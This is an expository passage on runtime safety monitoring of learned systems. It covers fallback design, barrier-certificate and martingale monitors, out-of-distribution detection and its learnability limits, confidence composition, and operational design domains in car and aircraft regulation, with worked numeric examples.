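The fallback can be dangerous. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, consider a drone that lands when its camera system becomes unreliable. If it simply drops, it may fall into trees or onto a road. They define a recovery set of states where the vehicle can stay safe without the camera system, such as standing on the ground in a field. During normal flight, the controller chooses only routes from which the drone could reach such a state within a fixed number of steps, using only the instruments that would still work if the camera system failed. The drone may have to take a detour, but the fallback is available whenever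 the alarm comes.

A fallback also needs enough control over the system. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who uses real devices to put extra load on one cell. Every reading is true, so signature checks pass and the monitor correctly switches to the fallback. The fallback kept the network safe with 2 extra sessions per period but failed with 5, because it could not shed load fast enough.

### Checking a certificate a few seconds ahead

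A monitor can calculate where a system could go next instead of waiting for it to reach a fixed threshold. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the system must be unable to move from zero to a negative number. If all these conditions hold, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

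A small neural network can learn such a function, but someone then has to check that it meets the conditions everywhere. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a single run visits only a tiny part of the space. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues therefore checks only the part the system might soon enter:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time, whatever the controller does within its known limits.
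3. If the region contains no unsafe state, the system carries on.
4. Otherwise the monitor checks the barrier conditions along the part of the boundary that lies in the region.
5. If a condition fails there, it triggers the fallback.

If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fallback needs h seconds, each check must look h + 2ε seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. The extra 2ε allows up to one interval for the calculation and another until the next result arrives. With an interval of 0.1 seconds and a fallback that needs 5 seconds, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds ahead.

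Henzinger and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier proved two small certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds and found a fault in a third in 6 seconds. It reached no result within two hours on a fourth certificate, which had eight layers of 16 neurons. Across 323 simulated approaches, the monitor reported violations for this undecided certificate in 5 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The satellite was not necessarily about to leave its safe zone in these runs, because the violation may lie in a part of the checked region that the satellite would never have entered.

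The average check took less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, which an average does not show. Henzinger and colleagues note that the workload can rise near the boundary, where a late answer would do the most damage.

### When the model behind the monitor is wrong

The look-ahead monitor relies on a model of the satellite's motion, and that model may be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem for systems with random behaviour. The certificates require a number to fall on average, and a change in the environment can make this false. A single rise does not show that this has happened, because it may be due to chance.

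Their monitor therefore bets against the certificate. In one example, a robot moves forward or slips back, and the certificate assumes that it slips in a quarter of its steps. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. If it stakes half its wealth on each step, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the assumed slip rate, the average factor is exactly 1, so the wealth does not grow on average. If the robot slips in half of its steps, the wealth typically grows by nearly 10 percent a step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps. The monitor raises an alarm at 20 because the wealth in a fair or losing game that starts at 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching that value.

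This monitor bounds false alarms over a run of any length, but it doesn't bound missed faults. In a simulated building that lost 8 percent of its heating, the best version of the monitor detected the change in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. Two other versions never detected it. In another system, a controller lost 5 percent of its effect, which broke the certificate at every step, yet each version missed the fault in more than half of the runs. A fallback that has to act within a few hundred observations would get no useful warning from such a monitor.

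### How much risk remains

Suppose a car's input restriction fails 0.001 times an hour, or once in 1,000 hours. The monitor misses 5 percent of these violations, and the fallback fails in 2 percent of those it detects. The remaining risk has two parts:

1. Missed violations: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 an hour.
2. Detected violations that the fallback fails to handle: 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.000019 an hour.

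Missed violations and fallback failures together make 0.000069 unhandled violations an hour, or one in about 14,500 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving one hour a day, would have one about every two weeks. A perfect fallback would reduce the rate only to 0.00005 an hour, while a perfect monitor would reduce it to 0.00002. A monitor that always raised an alarm would miss nothing, but the car would never leave its fallback. The calculation leaves out false alarms, which caused the taxiing monitor of Păsăreanu and colleagues to abort nearly every long run.

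Engineers can measure some of these figures better than others before deployment. The trial counts below are the smallest that support each figure with 95 percent confidence if no failures occur.

| Figure | How to measure it beforehand | What the measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback fails in 2% of cases | trigger it in 149 realistic trials | conditions that nobody tried |
| Monitor misses 5% of violations | cause 59 violations and count the alarms | kinds of violation that nobody thought of |
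| 0.001 violations an hour | record 3,000 hours in the same surroundings | later changes, and violations that no instrument recorded |

The fallback's failure rate is the easiest to measure because engineers can trigger the fallback whenever they like, and they can measure its reaction time in the same trials. Measuring the miss rate requires a representative set of violations. Sinha and colleagues calibrate their monitor in a few trials in the new surroundings, which requires examples of the failures it has to detect. The violation rate depends on the environment, so before deployment engineers can only estimate it from earlier operation in similar conditions.

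The fallback's 2 percent failure rate must also hold in the conditions where violations happen. If engineers test the brakes on dry roads but most violations happen on ice, where the fallback might fail in 20 percent of cases, the total rises to 0.00024 an hour. Adding a second learned component as a backup may help less than expected. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that redundant copies and variants of learned components can share the same faults.

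The 5 percent figure applies only if violations in deployment resemble those in the trials. An attacker who knows which violations the monitor misses can choose to cause only those, which makes the calculation unusable.

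## Can a system tell that its inputs no longer resemble its training data?

Many guarantees about learned systems depend on the inputs in deployment coming from the same process as the training data. Li and colleagues use this "no distribution shift" assumption to illustrate their definition of an assumption. It requires the running system's observations to follow the same probability distribution as the data that engineers used to train and calibrate the model. A range check only has to compare one number with two limits, but this assumption is about the process that produces the inputs, so no single input can prove or disprove it.

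Suppose 90 percent of a landing detector's training pictures show daylight and 10 percent show dusk, and the restriction is that deployment inputs follow the same distribution. One dusk frame is consistent with the restriction, but a month of nothing but dusk flights breaks it, even though every frame looks like a training picture. A picture that the training process could never produce would also show that the restriction is broken, but engineers have only a finite sample and don't know what else the process might have produced.

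Engineers use two kinds of check. A per-input detector scores each input and raises an alarm if the input looks out-of-distribution, meaning unlike inputs from the process that generated the training data. A stream test collects evidence over many inputs and raises an alarm if, as a group, they no longer fit that process.

### Scoring one input

The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and look like probabilities. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, the network chose a digit with a probability of at least 0.95. This can happen because softmax only compares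 the ten digits with one another and has no option for "not a digit".

A method called ODIN reduces this overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose the top score for a picture of a digit leads each of the other nine by 12 points, and the top score for a picture of a shoe leads by 6. Ordinary softmax turns these top scores into probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.98, which both look certain. With a temperature of 3, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.45, and a threshold of 0.6 separates them. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, these settings filtered out a large part of the clothing and maintained performance on digits. They note that they tried no foreign material other than clothing, and they cite their own test as an example of unprincipled data collection.

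Other detectors monitor values inside the network. Each neuron produces a number for every input, and engineers can record which numbers are normal. If a neuron's values follow a bell curve, about 99.7 percent of them lie within three standard deviations of the average, so flagging values outside that range causes false alarms on about 0.3 percent of normal inputs. If the values don't follow a bell curve, as few as 88.9 percent may lie within that range, and the false-alarm rate for that neuron could be as high as 11 percent.

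Checking each neuron separately also misses unusual combinations. Suppose two neurons tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that puts one of them 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the other 1.5 below passes both checks, though that combination is extremely rare. The Mahalanobis distance from the centre accounts for the correlation. It is 6.7 for this input, compared with 1.5 for an input that puts both neurons 1.5 standard deviations above average.

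Activation monitors record which neurons are on, not their exact values. If the training data produced the patterns 1100 and 1110 in a group of four neurons, the pattern 0011 is new and triggers an alarm. To reduce false alarms, engineers can also accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a single position, such as 1111.

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer over the whole dataset and adds a small margin, so it never raises an alarm on that data. Engineers can also use the box in a safety proof by verifying that the later layers never produce an unsafe output for any values inside it. The proof is much easier because it leaves out the camera image and the early layers, and the monitor checks on every frame that the values are inside the box. But a sunset picture could also produce values inside the box, and the proof then shows only that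 the network's output stays within limits, not that it matches the scene. Using several smaller boxes around clusters of training data makes this less likely.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the restriction, and a detector catches 95 percent of these but also raises an alarm for 5 percent of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, the counts are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
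|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the restriction | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9 percent) are real. A camera delivering ten frames a second would cause a false alarm about every two seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent while the detection rate stayed the same.

Common benchmark measures don't reveal this problem. One of them, AUC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random ordinary input as more normal than a random foreign one. AUC doesn't depend on how rare foreign inputs are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the table has an AUC of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

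Engineers could require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If errors on successive frames were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01 percent and still catch 86 percent of foreign scenes on the first three frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, so one false alarm is likely to be followed by others. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would also cover another 4 metres after the first alarm while the system waited for the third.

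### Betting that the process has changed

A conformal test martingale avoids a separate yes-or-no decision on every input. It tests whether the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. The test works as follows:

1. It gives each new input a strangeness score, such as the distance to the nearest training example.
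2. It counts how many earlier inputs have a higher score, adds a random number between 0 and 1, and divides by the number of inputs so far. If 4 of 99 earlier inputs are stranger than the new one, the result p lies between 0.04 and 0.05.
3. It bets on p being small. The test starts with a wealth of 1, which it triples if p is below 0.2 and halves otherwise.
4. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100.

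If the inputs are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier results were. The average factor in step 3 is then 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. The wealth in a fair game is called a martingale. As with the certificate monitor of Giacobbe and colleagues, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. This bound holds however long the stream is, whereas a detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm.

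As with that monitor, the bound doesn't limit how often the test misses a change. If a change at the start puts 60 percent of the p-values below 0.2, the wealth typically grows by 47 percent per input and reaches 100 after about 12 inputs. A later change takes longer to detect because the wealth typically shrinks by 28 percent per input during normal operation. After 100 ordinary inputs, the test would need about 100 strange ones to recover, and in practice more, because the strange inputs join the comparison group and soon stop looking strange. Engineers can restart the bet at regular intervals, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

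Exchangeability is also a strong requirement for camera images. Frames from a single flight come in a natural order, such as the river after the park, so the test could raise an alarm on a normal flight. Taking one random frame from each flight would help if the flights are independent, but collecting the 12 inputs would then take 12 flights. An alarm shows that the process has changed at some point, but not which inputs are foreign or whether the system handles them badly.

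### Learning to recognise what nobody has collected

Engineers usually train a per-input detector on ordinary inputs alone, since nobody can collect examples of everything else. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this can work. They consider a set of possible worlds, each with one process that generates ordinary inputs and another that generates foreign ones. The learner receives examples of ordinary inputs only. They call detection learnable if some learner's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, at a rate that holds in every world in the set.

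If the set contains every possible world, detection is not learnable. The argument depends on how the error changes with α, the share of foreign inputs in deployment. The training data contain no foreign inputs, so the learner's choice of classifier can't depend on α. The error of any fixed classifier is

(1 − α) × (error on ordinary inputs) + α × (error on foreign inputs)

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The learner can therefore match the lowest achievable error at every α only if that forms a straight line too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that both processes produce the same single picture. A classifier that accepts it has error α, and one that rejects it has error 1 − α. The lowest achievable error rises to 0.5 at α = 0.5 and then falls back to zero, so no single classifier achieves it throughout.

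Ruling out such overlap is not enough. Suppose the training pictures have brightness values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a frame arrives with a value of 0.5. In one world every value from 0.2 to 0.6 is ordinary. In another, foreign pictures have a brightness of exactly 0.5 and ordinary ones never do. The training data fit both worlds. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable without overlap if three conditions hold:

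- For every input, some available classifier would reject it.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept.
- The classifiers have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of inputs they can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

Ordinary neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in standard learning theory. But when unfamiliar inputs don't overlap with the training distribution, fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different pictures that meeting it has little practical value.

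The positive results require more knowledge about the world. If ordinary inputs can come from only finitely many possible processes, detection is learnable exactly when a single classifier can be nearly the best both for the ordinary inputs and for every foreign process that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say this covers images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style, and they advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUC, so ranking inputs without choosing a threshold does not avoid the limit.

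Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic to explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. They relax the definition, so that the learner may keep collecting examples until it has enough, without a limit that anyone can state in advance. They also disprove a conjecture from the earlier work, because they find that detection can be unlearnable even in this weaker sense when there is no overlap. Additional assumptions change the answer:

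| What engineers assume | Learnable with enough examples? | Can they state in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| no overlap | no | no |
| a gap larger than τ between ordinary and foreign inputs | yes | yes, if ordinary inputs fill a region of limited size |
| no overlap, and the probability density of one group changes smoothly | yes | yes, on the same condition |
| no overlap, and every mixture of two ordinary inputs is also ordinary | no, with two or more dimensions | no |
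| the same, and ordinary inputs have a probability density | yes | no |

With a gap larger than τ, the learner can accept an input if it lies within τ of a training example and reject it otherwise. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training data fill the space. Filling the space may take a lot of data. Suppose each feature ranges from 0 to 1, τ is 0.1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one feature. Five well-placed examples cover one feature, but covering ten features takes 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million.

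The rule also depends on there being a real gap between the training data and foreign inputs, which the training data can't confirm because they contain no foreign inputs. Relying on the detector therefore still requires an assumption about the environment, that any foreign inputs will be far from the training data. This may be much easier to defend than the assumption it replaces, that no foreign inputs will arrive.

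Even a good score needs a threshold, and the scores of ordinary inputs may drift after deployment. Operators might then reset the threshold using recent inputs, without knowing which are foreign. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this approach by comparing two cases. Suppose the operator wants alarms on 5 percent of ordinary inputs. In the first case, 5 percent of recent inputs are foreign, and their scores match those of the strangest 5 percent of ordinary inputs. In the second, no inputs are foreign, but the ordinary ones have become a little stranger. If the recent scores are identical in both cases, any procedure without labels sets the same threshold.

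In the world with foreign inputs, 9.75 percent of recent inputs score above the old threshold: 5 percent are foreign, and 4.75 percent are the strangest of the rest. In the other world, all 9.75 percent are ordinary, so the new threshold may let only 5 percent trigger an alarm. The procedure therefore catches at most 5/9.75, or 51 percent, of the foreign inputs, whereas the old threshold would have caught them all. In general, the ceiling is

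κ = α / (π + α(1 − π))

where α is now the permitted false-alarm rate and π the share of foreign inputs. The ceiling applies to what anyone can guarantee in the worst case. In the paper's more favourable experiments, the median detection rate was 81, 75 and 54 percent of what a threshold set with full knowledge achieved, falling as the ceiling fell.

### Unfamiliar but harmless, familiar but wrong

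Even a perfect novelty detector may give the wrong warning, because it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. A drone that has never flown over red roofs may still find every road, and a network can misread a scene of exactly the kind it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a related criticism, that detectors treat high uncertainty or a large distance between features as if it meant the input was unlike the training data. A network can be uncertain about a blurred digit that does resemble its training data, and it was not uncertain about the clothing pictures, which did not.

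The runway network of Dario and colleagues shows that a network can often be right on unfamiliar inputs and still make many errors on familiar ones. It erred on 20.2 percent of the clear pictures and 29.3 percent of the foggiest ones, with 2,212 pictures in each set. A perfect fog detector would raise an alarm on all 2,212 foggy pictures, although the network was right on 1,564 of them. It would also miss all 447 errors on the clear pictures, about 41 percent of the errors across both sets.

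One reply is that monitors should predict failure instead of novelty. This is difficult because the system can't compare its answer with the truth while it runs. Cheng and colleagues list indirect signs of an error, such as a disagreement with another sensor, a result that violates the laws of physics, or an object that disappears for one frame and then returns. These signs can suggest an error whether or not the scene is familiar, but they can also miss one. If a network overlooks a pedestrian in every frame, its output is consistent from frame to frame. Engineers can also train a second model to predict the first one's errors, but this approach assumes that future failures will resemble past ones.

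### From separate alarms to confidence in the guarantee

Another reply is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof of safety. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that nobody knows how far an out-of-distribution picture of a stop sign undermines a guarantee against collisions. Their method, CoCo, has three steps:

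1. Engineers verify a model of the system and write down a combination of assumptions that is enough for safety, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. They build a monitor for each assumption. It estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and they calibrate it on recorded data, so that an assumption with an estimate of 0.8 holds in about 80 percent of cases.
3. They combine the estimates into one, which serves as the confidence that the guarantee applies.

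If the monitors report 0.9 for A₁ and 0.8 for A₂, and the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the assumptions tend to fail together, for instance because fog breaks both, the true probability can be as high as 0.8, so the product is too low. If they never fail together, the true probability is 0.7, so the product is slightly too high. Averaging the two estimates would give 0.85, which is too high in every case.

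Confidence in the assumptions predicts safety only if the system usually fails when the assumptions fail. Ruchkin and colleagues call such assumptions safety-relevant. Engineers can measure how often the system stays safe after an assumption fails, which addresses the objection that novel inputs can be harmless.

They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural network controllers. In one, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 110 steps. A₁ limits the combinations of starting position and sensor error, and A₂ requires the car to move as the model predicts on the gentler of two possible slopes. In the other, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. A₁ limits the vehicle's position and heading, and A₂ requires it to move as modelled. On average, a fin got stuck in a third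 of the runs, which violated A₂.

When the assumptions failed, the car still reached the top in 18 percent of cases, and the vehicle stayed in its corridor in 6 percent. Most violations were therefore dangerous. The table gives the AUC for predicting safety, where 0.5 is guesswork, and the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes:

| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: gap | Vehicle: AUC | Vehicle: gap |
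|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ alone | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| A₂ alone | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination predicted safety better than either monitor alone, though some gave less accurate confidence estimates. The last two methods need data from both monitors at the same moments, whereas the product allows separate teams to develop and calibrate their own monitors. The data came from 2,002 runs of the car but only 194 of the vehicle, and engineers chose the kinds of violation in both.

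An overestimate is worse than an underestimate because it can keep the system running when it should switch to its fallback. In both cases, the product's confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes by about 18 percentage points in the worst range of values. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence, which removed the overestimate for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The car's monitor for A₂ had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90 percent, where an operator would be most inclined to trust it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final judgment about safety.

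## How are operating limits checked in cars and aircraft?

Engineers who build automated cars and aircraft put many of their input restrictions in an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they designed the system to operate. The term comes from J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. In J3016, these conditions include weather, light, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent.

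The standard also defines levels of automation, which differ in whether the driver or the system must detect that the car is leaving its domain. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises it and decides where to use the automation. At Level 3 the system must detect that it is about to leave its domain and alert a person to take over. At Level 4 it must also be able to reach a safe state without anyone's help. Level 5 has no domain limits.

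A written domain looks much like a checklist. ISO 34503, an international standard for writing one, groups the entries into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. To find out what a car can check, it is more useful to group them by where the information comes from. A robotaxi company might write a domain containing these conditions:

| Condition | How the car finds out | Source of error |
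|---|---|---|
| its own speed is at most 100 km/h | measures it at the wheels | worn or replaced tyres |
| it is inside the service area | measures its position and compares it with a stored map | poor satellite reception between tall buildings |
| no water on the road is too deep to cross | infers it from camera and laser data | the surface doesn't show the depth |
| the lane is open to traffic | infers it from cones, signs and barriers | somebody has knocked over a cone |
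| no flash flood warning is in force | receives it from a weather service | the water arrives before the warning |
| no roadworks are planned on the route | receives it from the road authority | the crew starts early |

The car can check the first two conditions just by comparing its measurements with the limits. Checking the middle two depends on perception software, which is awkward because the domain exists partly to keep that software away from scenes it can't handle. If the cameras miss a flooded lane, the car has no indication that it has left its domain. The last two depend on messages from other organisations, and the absence of a message could mean either that there is nothing to report or that a message is late.

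A domain can also have legal force. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain in which a company may run driverless cars. For example, *Advice Letter 0004* from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, refers to an expanded domain that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025.

### A limit in the manual and a limit in the car

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can join or leave only at ramps. This highway had ordinary crossings, but nothing in the car stopped the driver from switching Autopilot on there.

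The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, can recommend changes but can't order them. In its 2017 report on the crash, it concluded that drivers could keep misusing such systems unless the systems worked only in the conditions they were designed for. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to enforce this limit. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can regulate cars, to develop a way of verifying those safeguards.

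On 1 March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot switched on hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system as a contributing cause, along with NHTSA's failure to develop a method for verifying such limits. Tesla replied that domain limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use.

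J3016 partly supports Tesla, since it leaves that decision to the driver at Level 2. But its definition of a domain covers every level of driving automation, so a Level 2 system has a domain even if the driver has to watch its limits. The NTSB objected on practical grounds, because drivers had died while using the system outside its domain.

This limit would also have been fairly easy to enforce, because a map can distinguish a motorway from a road with crossings. General Motors' Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, compares the car's position with a stored map and works only on roads the company has approved. Autopilot's monitor checked whether the driver's hands were turning the wheel slightly, which gives information about the driver's attention but not about the road.

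In October 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla to ask again for the safeguards. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA found that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The new software gave drivers more warnings, especially outside motorways, but still let them use automatic steering there. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall in April 2024. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. According to a headline on the page of Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), Tesla has since avoided the suspension of its California licence by dropping "Autopilot" marketing terms.

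### What the 2026 UN regulations require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters. The rules are set out in two documents because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Under UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write the agreed rules into their own national law. Both numbers come from GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

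Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The official notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July allows six months for objections, although UN News expected the regulation to take effect in about a month.

Earlier vehicle rules typically set a test and a pass mark. The new drafts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) states that the safety case must show that the system can safely perform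 the entire driving task, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

Such an argument must describe the conditions it covers, but the first versions of both regulations did not address a taxonomy for describing them, according to a working-group list on GlobalAutoRegs. Two manufacturers could therefore both exclude "heavy rain" but mean different rates of rainfall. An assessor can still ask each of them for a number, but comparing the two cars will take more work.

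Even a familiar term such as "other road user" can be hard to define. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition. The draft already described the behaviour of animals as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

The wording on fallbacks changed too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records that one table now refers to a "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" instead of a "minimal risk manoeuvre". The new phrase describes the state the vehicle should end up in, rather than an action such as braking to a halt. This could matter on a flooded road, where a car might complete its braking manoeuvre but stop in rising water.

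UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, shows how detailed a requirement for detection and response can be. It separates planned events, such as the end of the motorway, from unplanned ones, such as sudden roadworks. Before a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver did nothing. It normally has to give the driver at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it should then brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At the top speed of 130 kilometres an hour:

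1. The car travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds.
2. It needs another 163 metres to stop.
3. It must therefore make its request at least 524 metres before the motorway ends.

For an unplanned event, the car makes the request when it detects the event, and by then it may be much too close for this sequence. The manufacturer must also have a strategy for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as driving more slowly in poor visibility. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to ask, so the vehicle and the company's remote staff must handle the whole response. The new regulations also did not at first address remote assistance.

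The new rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data and manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their systems perform after approval. This could reveal a badly defined operating domain, but only after cars have driven in it.

### Monitoring an aircraft's domain in flight

For unmanned aircraft, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has turned written limits into monitors with RTLola, a language developed by computer scientists in Saarbrücken. An RTLola specification describes streams of data. Input streams come from the aircraft's sensors, output streams are calculations on them, and a trigger reports when a condition becomes true. Three limits for a camera-based detector might look like this, slightly simplified:

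```
trigger altitude > 60.0  "above the tested height"
trigger abs(roll) > 20.0  "camera tilted too far"
trigger @1Hz frame.aggregate(over: 2s, using: count) < 10  "too few images"
```

The first two lines compare a reading with a limit. The third line counts, once a second, the images that arrived in the last two seconds, so it restricts a sequence of inputs. A range check on single images could not detect a missing image, because there would be no value to check.

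*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how such a specification becomes a monitor on DLR's ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft. A program checks the specification for consistency, calculates the resources the monitor will need, and then translates the specification into a circuit on a separate configurable chip. The circuit evaluates many conditions in parallel and is formally guaranteed not to interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. Without that guarantee, the monitor could create a hazard by slowing down the flight software.

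DLR has since applied the same approach to an operational design domain. Its engineers translated a domain model into RTLola monitors and flew them with a camera-based detector of people on the ground, which can help an aircraft avoid flying over or landing on someone. A flight like this tests whether the monitors keep up with real sensor data and raise an alarm when the aircraft crosses a limit. It provides much weaker evidence about whether the limits are correct. For example, if the detector starts missing people at 50 metres, a monitor with a limit of 60 metres will raise its alarm too late even if it works as designed.

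A monitor can sometimes check a condition that no onboard sensor measures. For example, software with a clock and a satellite receiver can calculate the sun's height above the horizon from the date, the time and the aircraft's position. The calculation doesn't account for clouds or shadows.

### Learning where a component works

Someone still has to decide where the limits should be, and for a neural network the designers may not know. In *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022), Torfah and colleagues learn the limits from the system's behaviour. They treat the system as a black box, so the method needs no access to the network's internal workings:

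1. Engineers simulate many runs, varying such things as the weather and the traffic.
2. The simulator labels each run according to whether the system met its safety requirement.
3. A learning program builds a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations available on board, whether the system is about to leave its domain.
4. A search looks for runs in which the monitor is wrong and adds them to the training data, and the program learns again.
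5. Engineers test the finished monitor on new runs to estimate how often it errs.

The third step uses less information than the second. In the simulator, engineers know the exact distance to every car and the depth of every puddle. The monitor may use only what the real vehicle could observe, so the program has to find observable signs of danger, perhaps a combination of low brightness and high speed. If a dangerous situation and a safe one produce the same sensor readings, the monitor can't tell them apart.

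The final test can bound the monitor's error rate, just as repeated trials can bound a fallback's, but the bound holds only for runs drawn in the same way from the same simulator. Torfah and colleagues evaluated the method on a simulated driving task. A rule learned there applies on a real road only to the extent that the simulated rain affects the cameras as real rain does.

A learned domain also differs in meaning from a written one because it describes where the system did work, rather than where its designers intend it to work. If the learned monitor raises alarms on clear afternoons with long shadows, which the written domain allows, the engineers have found a defect in the system. They can retrain the network or remove those afternoons from the written domain, but they shouldn't simply adjust the monitor until it matches the written domain.

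In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the domain of the whole operation from that of the learned component, and expects applicants to trace the parameters of one to those of the other. For example, visibility of at least five kilometres might be a parameter of the operation, and minimum image contrast a parameter of the component. EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the limits where its performance is assured, both in range and in distribution. Checking the range takes simple comparisons, but checking the distribution requires detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is difficult even with guidance. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation, which would make such guidance more formal.

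### A car that detected the water and drove in

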